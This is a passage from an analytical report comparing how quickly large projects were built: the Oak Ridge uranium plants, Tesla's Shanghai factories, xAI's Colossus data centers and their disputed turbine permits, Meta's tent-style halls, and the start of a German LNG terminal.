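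In that arrangement, S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to a little under 0.9%, K-25 raised it to about 23%, and Y-12 raised it to about 89%. Y-12 benefited greatly from the enriched feed because a calutron can process only a limited amount of uranium, however enriched it is. A kilogram of uranium-235 is spread through about 141 kilograms of natural uranium but only 4.3 kilograms of K-25's product. Leaving aside losses, Y-12 therefore had to process about one-thirtieth as much material to get the same amount of uranium-235.

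The sequence also worked around each method's weaknesses. K-25 no longer needed the troublesome upper stages of its cascade. S-50 only had to do the first small step of enrichment, so it avoided the long start-up that had ruled it out in 1943. Nobody had planned this sequence in 1942. The officials who first rejected thermal diffusion had judged it as a complete route to a bomb, for which it was a bad choice. Groves later wrote that he would have built S-50 much sooner, and bigger, if he had appreciated what it could do.

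The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 used this uranium. Only about 64 kilograms were available, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), so the designers never tested the weapon.

### What the duplication bought

By the end of 1945, K-25 had cost about $512 million, Y-12 about $478 million, and the laboratory that included X-10 about $27 million. S-50 had cost about $16 million, although Abelson remembered it as $25 million in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-50 Plant*. K-25 and Y-12 together made up nearly half of the $2.2 billion that Gosling gives for the whole Manhattan Project.

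The usual argument for parallel bets applies only partly to Oak Ridge. If three methods each have an even chance of working by a deadline, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is 87.5%. Trying them one at a time might eventually give the same assurance, but each failure would use up a year or more. The methods at Oak Ridge were not independent, because they competed for the same skilled workers and scarce parts. All three worked partially, and the money bought a combination that no single method would have provided.

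S-50 is the only one of the four plants with a rough estimate of the time it saved. According to the Department of Energy's history, it sped up the delivery of weapons-grade uranium by about a week. The plant cost $16 million, while the Manhattan Project was spending about $100 million a month in mid-1944, or roughly $23 million a week. S-50 was therefore not obviously a waste, even before counting the value of ending the war sooner.

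Y-12 is harder to judge because it was essential in 1945, but gaseous diffusion turned out to be cheaper, and the government began closing the electromagnetic plant soon after the war. A builder with no deadline would have waited for K-25 and saved most of Y-12's $478 million cost. Groves could justify the expense because the country was already spending far more on the rest of the war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the entire project at about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, less than a third of American wartime spending on tanks.

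The ten weeks at S-50 are impressive but limited evidence of the shortest possible construction time, because the crew was copying a simple, modular design next to an existing steam supply. Even then, the plant did not produce much until the following year. Y-12 is a better guide to building a plant for an unproven process. Its builders had a racetrack ready for trials in about eight months, and the engineers then spent more than a year getting the plant to work properly. With faster construction, the magnets would have short-circuited a few weeks earlier, but the engineers would still have had to find the fault.

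## Tesla's Shanghai car factory, 2019

Tesla's first car factory outside the United States is in Lingang, an industrial district on the coast southeast of central Shanghai. Tesla built it in peacetime, largely with borrowed money, to make a car it was already selling. Unlike the engineers at Oak Ridge, Tesla's did not have to invent a process, so the factory is a better guide to how fast a company can build an ordinary plant.

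### From agreement to planned output

Tesla reached an agreement with Shanghai in July 2018 and started construction on January 7, 2019, according to *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, 2020). The local planning office issued a compulsory purchase order for the land in August 2018 and put the plots up for bids in September, for electric-car manufacturing only. Tesla was the sole bidder. It signed the contract on October 17, paying 973 million yuan (about $140 million) for 864,885 square meters (Monika, 2018, *Tesla attains right to use 864,885-square meter land from Shanghai government*).

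A consulting firm released the environmental assessment on October 24, and the public had ten working days to comment. The land sale was only a week earlier, so the firm must have started the assessment before Tesla had the land. Crews were leveling the site in December, and the construction permit allowed building work from the end of that month.

| Event | Date | Months from agreement | Months from ground-breaking |
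|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla and the city sign an agreement | July 2018 | 0 | – |
| Tesla signs the land contract | October 17, 2018 | 3 | – |
| Crews level the site | December 2018 | 5 | – |
| Ground-breaking ceremony | January 7, 2019 | 6 | 0 |
| Main power supply starts | October 17, 2019 | 15 | 9 |
| Tesla makes complete cars on a trial basis | October 2019 | 15 | 9 |
| First 15 cars go to employees | December 30, 2019 | 18 | 12 |
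| First cars go to the public | January 7, 2020 | 18 | 12 |
| Output reaches about 3,000 cars a week | February 2020 at the earliest | at least 19 | at least 13 |

Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives the construction time as ten months. That is slightly too long if counted from the ceremony and about right if counted from the start of site work in December. The land contract had given Tesla three years to start production.

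Reaching the planned rate took longer. Xinhua's *Top speed at Tesla Shanghai gigafactory* (August 2019) put the expected initial output at about 3,000 cars a week, which matches the first phase's planned 150,000 a year. In early January 2020, Tesla said it had made just under 1,000 cars fit for sale and had shown that the plant could run at more than 3,000 a week. That rate excluded battery packs, which the factory had begun making only in late December. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Hits 2019 Guidance* (2020) put the sustained rate at just over 1,000 a week, and Fortune (2020) reported that the supply of locally made packs was limiting output.

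The pandemic then closed the plant from late January until February 10. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reported output of around 3,000 cars a week once the factory was fully operating again. The lead time was therefore at least 19 months, including about two weeks of shutdown. Davidson and Hadshar's "less than a year" is a fair description of the build time only.

### What took 168 working days

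Many accounts give a much shorter time for the Shanghai factory, based on the number 168, which comes from the factory's grid connection. On October 17, 2019, the state-owned utility State Grid began supplying the factory through a new 220-kilovolt connection. *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (Monika, 2019) reported, citing the state news agency Xinhua, that 168 working days had passed between Tesla's application and the first power.

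The 168 working days span about eight calendar months. Counting back that far from October 17 gives a date in February 2019, when crews had already been on the site for about two months. The 168 days therefore exclude the start of construction and everything after the power came on.

Later writers applied the figure of 168 working days to more and more of the project. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*, the period runs from permits to the power hookup in the text, but to "a finished plant" in the summary. The article also converted the figure to about six months, which would be right only for calendar days. The Project Management Institute's *Tesla Gigafactory Shanghai* (2020) gave 168 working days as the time from permitting to final electrical work. A Caixin Global photo caption (2021) gave it as the time to finish building the factory.

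In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites Tesla's Shanghai factory as an example of a current best practice of about six months for large industrial facilities. He writes that Tesla built it in 168 days, but omits the word "working" before "days". Construction actually took about ten months. The mistake has little effect on his main growth estimate, which allows for slower construction than that.

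### The grid connection

According to *Lingang New Area aims to be world-class trade zone* (Lin, 2019), State Grid laid 55 kilometers of cable and about 17 kilometers of ducts for the power connection in less than six months, almost half the time a project of this size usually needs. The remaining two months or so of the 168 working days presumably went on the application and design.

The grid connection was probably on the critical path. By September 20 the main building was basically complete, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Construction Progress September 20, 2019* (2019) reported, while the substation still needed a few weeks. Tesla had been testing machines since August, so the site must have had some electricity already. But Bloomberg's *Tesla's Chinese Plant Gets Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* describes the new line as raising the supply to the level needed for preliminary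 production. If State Grid had built the line at the usual pace, it would have opened in the spring of 2020, which might have delayed the first cars by up to six months.

State Grid also built the power supply in stages. The first stage supplied 40,000 kilovolt-amperes, an eighth of what the finished factory would need. Pandaily's *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Up and Running for Production* quotes Song Gang, Tesla's manufacturing director for the region, crediting the utility with preparing in advance and working overtime. A utility can prepare early for any customer it knows about, but its crews cannot work overtime for all of them at once.

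### Approvals, loans and labor

Shanghai's officials wanted the factory and arranged their work to suit it. Ivan Su, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that he was surprised by how little time the regulatory process took. He saw the speed of the land purchase and the loans from state-owned banks as signs of strong support from Beijing.

The dates suggest that officials handled approvals in parallel and in stages. The environmental assessment overlapped with the land sale, and the main plant received its acceptance certificate in August 2019, when the building that was reportedly the battery workshop still had no walls.

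The final approvals may have delayed Tesla, but a faster license would probably not have increased output much, because battery packs were unavailable until late December. In October the plant was making complete cars, but Tesla still needed to finalize its manufacturing license before it could deliver them or increase production. The industry ministry put Tesla on its list of approved carmakers that month. Tesla vice president Tao Lin later said the plant was ready to produce but was waiting for another approval, according to Electrek.

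Until 2018, a foreign carmaker in China had to share ownership of its factory with a Chinese partner. Tesla was the first foreign carmaker the government allowed to own its factory outright, so it did not have to negotiate a joint venture or get a partner's agreement to reuse its own methods.

Chinese banks supplied much of the money for the factory. They lent Tesla 3.5 billion yuan (about $520 million) early in 2019, when the company needed money. Its cash fell from $3.7 billion to $2.2 billion in the first three months of that year. In December the banks replaced the first loan with one of up to 9 billion yuan, secured on the factory, and added 2.25 billion yuan for working capital, according to a US securities filing by Tesla cited in Wolf Street's *Tesla, Hit by Sagging US Sales, Goes Full-China with Design Center*. Until 2023, the city also taxed Tesla's profits at 15% instead of the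 usual 25%.

The general contractor was a subsidiary of China State Construction Engineering, a large state-owned builder. According to Teslarati, a site worker said construction went on around the clock, and a surveyor compared the method to stacking building blocks. Factory labor was a smaller constraint at first, since a single shift produced the factory's output of about 1,000 cars a week in early 2020.

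### What the factory cost

PMI gives the cost as $2 billion, but this is probably too high for the factory that opened in 2019. The figure likely comes from the land contract, which required Tesla to invest 14 billion yuan (about $2 billion) by the end of 2023. Tesla's total capital spending worldwide was $1.24 billion in the 12 months to September 2019. Unless Tesla had left very large bills unpaid, the plant that made the trial cars must have cost much less than $2 billion.

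Tesla reported that the Shanghai plant cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its Model 3 production system in the United States. Tesla's fastest factory was thus also a cheap one, whereas Hanford and Oak Ridge put speed well ahead of cost. The American system was expensive partly because it was Tesla's first attempt at mass-producing the Model 3, and the comparison does not show what the Shanghai factory would have cost if built more slowly. But any premium for speed was small enough for a commercial company to bear.

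### A familiar car and imported parts

Like the builders of S-50 at Oak Ridge, Tesla saved time in Shanghai by copying something that already existed. The plant made the Model 3, which Tesla had been producing at Fremont, California, since 2017. Tesla had struggled badly to increase production there, in a period that Musk called "production hell". The Driven, a website about electric cars, reported that Musk expected the lessons from Fremont to make Shanghai's ramp-up steadier. Tesla also simplified the production line.

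The factory also did less at first than it does now. By Tesla's account, about 30% of the content of the first cars came from China. The rest arrived as parts and subassemblies from abroad, so Tesla could begin assembly before it had found and tested local suppliers for everything. By December 2025 the local share was 95%, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. In effect, Tesla built the part of the factory that it needed to start selling cars and postponed the rest. The drawback was that battery packs, which came last, limited output.

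Tesla built the assembly plant in ten months, but the car was already established and the company had a functioning supply chain on another continent. A new carmaker, or an economy that had to make all its own parts, would need longer.

The fast construction does not seem to have harmed the factory. It delivered 851,000 cars in 2025, 52% of Tesla's worldwide total, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai Gigafactory powers over half of Tesla's deliveries in 2025* (2026).

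### The Megafactory as a second try

Tesla has built quickly in Shanghai more than once. According to PMI, it finished the main building of the factory's second phase, for a larger car called the Model Y, less than five months after launching the expansion. Model Y production began at the end of 2020. But the second phase was next to a working factory, with power, staff and contractors already there.

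The Shanghai Megafactory is a better test. This separate plant makes Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container that store electricity for the grid. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla expands into China's grid market* (2025) records that Tesla broke ground on May 23, 2024, and completed the building seven months later, on December 26. The first Megapack came off the line on February 11, 2025, a little under nine months after ground-breaking, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025).

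Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory started production only a few weeks faster than the car factory, which made its first complete cars after nine months. Chen, in *Tesla's Shanghai Megapack factory goes from groundbreaking to production in 9 months*, puts the difference at three months, but that counts the car factory's 12 months to first deliveries. The Megapack factory was also a much smaller project, with a budget of 1.45 billion yuan, about a tenth of what Tesla had promised to invest in the car factory.

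Tesla's later Megafactory took 22 months from contract to first product, compared with 15 months from agreement to first complete cars at the car factory. Tesla signed the Megafactory contract in April 2023 (Fortune, 2023) and broke ground 13 months later. The delay may have been Tesla's choice, because *Tesla secures major construction permit* (Shi, 2024) reports that the company confirmed its intention to build only in December 2023.

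From that point, Tesla used a new approval service that Lingang calls a "project service package". Officials meet the company before it settles its plans, explain the requirements it must meet, and agree on a sequence of milestones. When a problem involves several departments, one office resolves it with all of them. Lin-gang Special Area's *New Tesla Shanghai energy storage factory gets go-ahead* (2024) credits the package with simplifying the approvals. The energy storage factory received its construction permit in May 2024, about five months after Tesla began using the service. In 2018, the car factory took roughly as long to go from agreement to permit, so the package was not much faster than the special treatment Tesla had received before. Its value is that other companies can use it too. Shanghai made a similar change to power connections at the end of 2019, when the Shanghai Municipal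 Commission of Economy and Informatization introduced a single application, parallel approvals and deadlines.

The Megafactory took less than nine months to build, but its ramp-up was slow. The plan was for 10,000 Megapacks a year, and Lingang's officials had expected full-capacity production by the first quarter of 2025. *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory ships 1,000th Megapack to Europe* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that the 1,000th Megapack came off the line on July 29. The plant therefore averaged about 22% of its planned rate over its first five and a half months of production. Weak demand could have contributed to the shortfall.

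Both factories belong to the same company in the same district, so they are hardly independent trials. Toyota is now equipping a wholly owned, 14.6-billion-yuan factory for its Lexus brand elsewhere in Shanghai. China Daily's *Shanghai substation powers up Lexus' EV production plans* (2026) reports that the plant's dedicated substation opened in April 2026, before mass production began. Once the plant is running, its schedule will be a better test of whether factories for other companies can be built as quickly in Shanghai as Tesla's was.

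### Why Texas and Germany took longer

Musk called the Shanghai factory a "template for future growth". Tesla soon started two more car factories, one near Austin, Texas, and one near Berlin, but both took nearly twice as long to build.

| Factory | Agreement or announcement | Ground-breaking | First deliveries | Months from ground-breaking | Months from agreement or announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
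| Shanghai | July 2018 | January 2019 | December 2019 | 12 | 18 |
| Texas | July 2020 | July 2020 | April 2022 | 21 | 21 |
| Germany | November 2019 | May 2020 | March 2022 | 22 | 28 |

Permits explain part of the German delay. Tesla took six months to break ground after announcing the factory, and then built under provisional permits. The state government gave its final approval only in March 2022, the month the factory opened, so the approval may well have determined the opening date.

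Tesla broke ground in Texas in the month it announced the site, but took 21 months to deliver the factory's first cars, nine months longer than in Shanghai. Slow permits before construction therefore cannot explain the difference. Tesla's management cannot explain it either, because it was the same in both places and could draw on its experience in Shanghai.

That leaves labor and contractors, the scope of the job, and the pandemic, which disrupted supplies throughout the construction of the Texas and German plants. The scope was certainly larger in Texas, where the factory has about 930,000 square meters of floor space and Tesla introduced a redesigned Model Y with a new kind of battery pack. Shanghai began with a car that Tesla already knew how to make.

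The second phase in Shanghai suggests that scope and the pandemic do not fully explain why Tesla's Texas factory took longer. Tesla launched its Model Y project in Shanghai in January 2020 and was producing the car by the end of the year, despite the pandemic and even though the model was new to the site. The project benefited from the existing factory next door, but it also had the same kind of local builders and suppliers as in 2019. Shanghai's contractors and their round-the-clock crews probably saved several months compared with Texas. The exact number is uncertain because Tesla has never built a simple copy of an existing plant in Texas, or a factory as large and novel as the Texas one from scratch in Shanghai.

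## xAI's Colossus data centers, 2024 to 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, also founded xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. By xAI's count, its first data center, Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, took even less time than Tesla's Shanghai factory, but it also involved much less construction. For both Colossus and its successor, Colossus 2, xAI took over a large empty building and filled it with computers, so the records are mainly for equipping existing buildings and finding electricity quickly.

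The computers are racks of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove. Engineers give the size of a data center in megawatts. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* usually estimates total facility power at 1.2 or 1.4 times the IT power, depending on the owner.

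### The 122 days

According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company was told the project would take 24 months, finished it in 122 days, and then doubled it from 100,000 chips to 200,000 in 92 days. The 122-day figure is fairly accurate. Musk announced the first cluster on September 2, 2024, so a 122-day build would have started on May 3. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site, which would make the total 131 days.

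xAI's own timeline puts the 200,000-chip cluster at 276 days after ground-breaking, 154 days after the first cluster. The 92-day figure for the expansion covers only part of that interval. If the 92 days ended when the larger cluster was finished, they began about two months after the first cluster was finished.

xAI does not say who gave the 24-month estimate. SpaceX's stock-market filing compares Colossus with an industry benchmark of roughly two years for a 100-megawatt greenfield site, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. If the 24 months came from a similar estimate, it included putting up a building, and xAI already had one.

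The state of Colossus on day 122 is less clear. Epoch AI lists 25,000 chips on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, so by its count three-quarters of the cluster came online in the last three weeks. It also lists 139 megawatts of IT power for September 2, but it appears to have calculated this by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs, because the ratio is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip at each of the early dates. The figure therefore does not show that xAI had that much power available.

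Running all 100,000 chips at full power would have taken roughly 170 to 195 megawatts, including cooling. The Memphis utility could deliver about 50 megawatts that August. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposes xAI's turbines, counted at least 18 gas turbines on the site the same month and put their capacity at about 100 megawatts. Together, the utility and the turbines could have run between 75,000 and 90,000 chips at full power, or fewer if any turbines were down for maintenance. This estimate is crude because xAI may have added turbines after the count, but it suggests that the build time was measured to the point when the chips were installed and connected, slightly before xAI could run them all at full power.

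Nvidia, which made the chips, gave an even shorter time in October 2024, saying that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. That interval starts when the building, power and cooling are ready for the first racks, and ends when a training run begins on some part of the cluster. It is good evidence of how fast engineers can network racks and find and remove faulty parts, but it is almost no evidence of how long a data center takes to build.

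### What xAI did not have to build

Colossus occupies a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux. The site came with a finished shell, some grid power, and gas and water supplies, so xAI could skip the foundations, steel and roof. The main building of Tesla's Shanghai factory was basically complete after more than eight months, about twice as long as the whole Colossus build took.

Much of the remaining work happened off site. Musk said that the computer makers Dell and Supermicro were each assembling about half of the racks. A Supermicro rack held 64 chips along with their wiring and liquid-cooling pipes, and Supermicro tested it before shipping. At 64 chips per rack, the cluster needed about 1,500 racks. Factory workers could build them while electricians and pipe fitters were still converting the building, which took rack assembly off the critical path.

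The 122 days therefore don't include the months suppliers spent making chips and racks, or the time xAI spent finding the building and arranging to use it. S-50 at Oak Ridge was similar, except that its crews had to put up their own building.

### Power in three steps

Electricity was the hardest part. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, the utilities' timelines suggested that bringing the first cluster online would take years. xAI solved the problem with temporary equipment and replaced most of it later.

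The mobile gas generators came first, in June 2024. Each unit arrives complete on a trailer and needs only a fuel line, a cable and level ground. Renting also avoids the wait for a new machine, because someone else ordered the unit long ago. Aerial photographs later showed 35 turbines at the site.

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results, so power demand can jump or drop by many megawatts in a fraction of a second. A gas turbine is a heavy spinning machine and cannot change its output that fast. xAI therefore put Tesla Megapack batteries between the turbines and the chips. The batteries charge when demand dips and discharge when it peaks, which keeps the load on the turbines nearly steady. Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks at Colossus by May 2025.

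The last step was a proper grid connection, with substations to lower the transmission lines' voltage to a level the site could use. The grid was supplying 150 megawatts by May 2025, and Cleanview believes, based on satellite images, that another 150 megawatts has since become available. xAI then removed most of the temporary turbines, leaving 12.

Based on these dates, the generators saved roughly eight months. If xAI had waited for the first 150 megawatts from the grid, a cluster of 100,000 chips could not have run near full power until about spring 2025, and the build would have taken about a year instead of four months. xAI said it was quoted 24 months, and the existing building and the finished racks probably account for most of the remaining difference of about a year.

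xAI had to redo some of the quick work. In September 2025 it was taking out air-cooled chillers and adding large cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that the usable IT power fell from 340 megawatts to 268 until early November. By February 2026 the last of the air-cooled chillers were out of service and the third substation was connected. That was almost 22 months after work began. The permanent version of Colossus therefore took nearly as long as the original quotation, although by then it had more than twice the power of the first cluster.

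### Turbines without air permits

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The owner of an American power plant this size would normally need an air permit before installing the turbines. At Colossus, xAI ran turbines for about a year without one. The county health department said that portable units staying less than a year did not need a permit, while the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) argued that federal law contained no such exemption. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, fewer than half of the 35 visible in aerial photographs, and SELC appealed.

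For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power station. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) attributes the choice to opposition in Memphis, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests xAI may have wanted faster approval. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI the turbines would be exempt. It called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

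The number of turbines at Southaven grew from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 27 at the end of the year. By mid-May 2026, Cleanview had counted 59 in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. In March 2026, the regulator also approved 41 permanent generators, which are separate from these turbines, and SELC appealed that permit too.

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The NAACP said that the turbines then on the site could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and asked the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, a later Tom's Hardware article, puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Turbines added since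 then probably account for some of the increase.

xAI's main defense is that it relied on the regulator. When the NAACP asked in May for an emergency order to shut down the turbines, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. It also told a federal appeals court that the US military relies on Grok, xAI's AI model, for targeting, in an attempt to have the case paused, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) recounts.

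The Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, but the district court refused on October 19. The plaintiffs' lawyers called citizen suits an essential backstop for communities whose regulators fail to hold polluters to account (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but that the court did not have to follow that position. She wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law.

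An order to shut down the turbines would hurt xAI far more than a fine, because the possible fines look small compared with the value of the computing power. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $7.3 million a day if the court counted each of 59 turbines as one violation. Anthropic, the AI company that rents capacity at both Colossus sites, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day.

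The exemption also saved time. Mississippi approved the permanent generators in March 2026, five months after the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online, and none of them were in place by mid-May. If xAI had needed a permit to start, it might have obtained one sooner, but Colossus 2 would almost certainly have opened later. Part of the burden of building this fast falls on the people who live near the turbines, and the published figures for what Colossus cost don't include it.

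### Colossus 2 as a repeat

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues dated the start of Colossus 2 to March 7, 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis. By August 22, they counted 119 chillers outside it, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. They concluded that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

That comparison is about installed equipment, but Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* described it as 200 megawatts "up and running", which was premature. Epoch AI reports that several of the turbines in Mississippi were still not fully connected on September 8, and it dates the first working cluster to about October 19, nearly eight months after crews began clearing land on February 28. Eight months is still about half of the rivals' 15, and the gap is wider if those 15 months also ended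 when the cooling was installed.

SpaceX has published an even shorter time, 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Counting back from October 19 gives a start date of July 20. Musk had posted a picture of installed racks that month, so the 91 days cannot cover the whole conversion of the warehouse and may run from the arrival of the racks.

Epoch AI's dates put both sites on the same clock, starting with the first visible work.

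| Site and date | Days since work began | Estimated IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, August 11, 2024 | 109 | 35 |
| Colossus, September 2, 2024 | 131 | 139 |
| Colossus, February 17, 2025 | 299 | 278 |
| Colossus 2, October 19, 2025 | 233 | 239 |
| Colossus 2, April 6, 2026 | 402 | 490 |
| Colossus 2, June 15, 2026 | 472 | 946 |

xAI built the first cluster at each site at a rate of a little over 30 megawatts per month of work. The second site took longer to open than the first, but its first cluster was 70% larger. Work at Colossus 2 then sped up, bringing its average to about 60 megawatts a month by June 2026.

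xAI also relied on existing buildings and power infrastructure. The warehouse dated from 2023, and xAI later added a second one of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven. The old power station still had high-voltage lines to a nearby gas plant. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a rental company, supplied most of the early turbines, and xAI accounted for 67% of its order book. Few other builders, however skilled, could have had the same help at the same time. The site's third building is new construction, so it may be a better measure of what xAI can do without an existing shell. Its roof was half finished in June 2026, and Epoch AI expects the building to be complete in February 2027.

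The low cost reported for xAI's quick construction method does not cover the whole facility. An early draft of SpaceX's filing put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the figure from the later version. The figure cannot include the chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts at about $30 million per megawatt of server power. It may also leave out the power supply, since a company that rents turbines pays for them over time.

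The power supply has become a large expense since then. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, which is less than two months' rent at the price Anthropic pays. An owner earning that much rent can justify paying a great deal to open a few months early, unlike the owners of most of the slower data centers built before the AI boom.

Colossus 2 has not yet finished connecting to the grid, which was the last step for Colossus. In May 2026 it had no utility power. On November 29 Musk said that workers were connecting it to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power agency, for almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA has not given an amount of power, a date or a route for the line.

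### How long a gigawatt takes

In November 2025, Epoch AI published a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the time a data center takes to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total facility power. Colossus 2 was at the low end, and xAI expected it to reach one gigawatt in February 2026.

Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt of total facility power between early April and June 15, which was 13 to 15½ months after work began and two to four months behind the projection. Musk was already describing the site as a gigawatt cluster in January, when Epoch AI could find only 350 megawatts of cooling and moved its forecast to May, as 3DTested reported. The estimated IT power was 490 megawatts in early April, or at most about 690 megawatts for the whole facility. By June 15, the estimate was 946 megawatts of IT power, or more than 1.1 gigawatts in total. The computers alone took longer to reach a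 gigawatt. Epoch AI put the IT power at 1,246 megawatts in late November, up from 946 in a ranking published earlier that month.

SpaceX's claims are looser than either measure. In its *S-1/A*, an amended filing from June 2026, SpaceX says it was the first to deploy a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster, which it defines as approximately one gigawatt or more. It gives the combined computing power of both Colossus sites as about 1.0 gigawatt.

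Epoch AI's estimates also have wide margins of error. It often has to infer power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and the equipment's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on fan speed. Sharp images are also sporadic, so a site can pass a milestone weeks before outsiders can tell. Epoch AI says its estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of other evidence, such as chip counts, where it could compare them. For Colossus 2, the chip counts in SpaceX's filing support the June estimate.

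A bigger weakness of the 1-to-3.6-year range is that it consisted largely of forecasts. When Epoch AI published it, none of the five sites closest to a gigawatt had reached that mark, and some still hadn't a year later. The table compares the projected dates with the estimates from late November 2026, using multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4 to convert IT power into facility power.

| Site | Projected date for 1 gigawatt | IT power, late November 2026 (megawatts) | Approximate facility power (megawatts) |
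|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 | 1,240–1,450 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 | 1,500–1,740 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, in Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 | 760–890 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 | 810–950 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 | 990–1,150 |

Microsoft's and Meta's sites were probably still below a gigawatt six months or more after their projected dates, although the error margins are wide enough that either could have reached it. Colossus 2 had the shortest schedule and missed its date by less. The actual build times therefore probably range from more than 1 year to more than 3.6 years.

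The time xAI took to reach a gigawatt is weak evidence on its own that its lead comes from skill. In the earlier example of equally good builders with a median of 24 months, the fastest of five would finish within 15 months nearly half the time. The stronger evidence is that xAI was fast twice, and that each of its shortcuts removed a building, a grid connection or a permit from the critical path. Another company could copy these shortcuts if it could find an empty warehouse, turbines for rent and a willing regulator.

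### Meta's tents

Meta shortened construction in another way. In 2025 it began putting some of its AI computers at Prometheus, its campus in New Albany, Ohio, in long tent-like halls with a light frame and a fabric skin. The research firm SemiAnalysis described the design that July. Power and cooling equipment arrived as prefabricated modules, and there was no sign of the usual backup diesel generators. SemiAnalysis thought Meta might have to stop some computing on the hottest days of summer.

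xAI started with someone else's building, whereas Meta reduced what it needed from a building in the first place. A conventional hall has to last for decades and keep its computers running through almost anything, because a bank or a hospital may depend on them. A training run can tolerate more. The software regularly saves its progress, so a power cut costs the work done since the last save and the time needed to restart. If the owner accepts that risk, backup generators are no longer on the critical path, and neither are heavy walls and a permanent roof.

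Musk's companies take a similar approach. SpaceX's filing describes a five-step routine that begins by questioning requirements and deleting unnecessary parts and processes, and only later tries to speed up what is left. Deleting a requirement can save more time than adding resources to speed up a task, because the deleted task takes no time at all. But the resulting record is for a tent without backup power rather than a conventional data center.

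The tents did not make the whole campus quick to build either. Prometheus was probably still below one gigawatt in late November 2026. A light hall can save months on the shell, but the chips inside need as much electricity as they would in a concrete one. The lower standard may also suit fewer uses as AI companies sell more of their computing power to customers, who notice outages immediately.

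## A German gas terminal, and how much time permits take

xAI ran its turbines in Mississippi while it was still in dispute whether they needed a permit. Germany, short of gas in 2022, changed its permitting law instead. It had been getting roughly half its gas from Russia, and after Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the government wanted another source before the next winter. By December it had an import terminal at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast.

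The terminal handles liquefied natural gas (LNG), which exporters chill to about −163 °C so that tankers can carry it. Most of the terminal is a ship that takes LNG from the tankers, warms it with seawater until it turns back into gas, and sends the gas ashore.

### From contract to first gas

*Germany's first LNG terminal celebrates first anniversary* (Casey) reports that the government awarded the contract to Uniper, an energy company, in March 2022 and that the terminal went into service on December 21. The project therefore took about nine months, or ten if the decision dates from late February.

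| Event in 2022 | Date | Days from first pile |
|---|---|---|
| Port company applies to start work early | April 25 | −10 |
| State agency lets work start | April 29 | −6 |
| First pile | May 5 | 0 |
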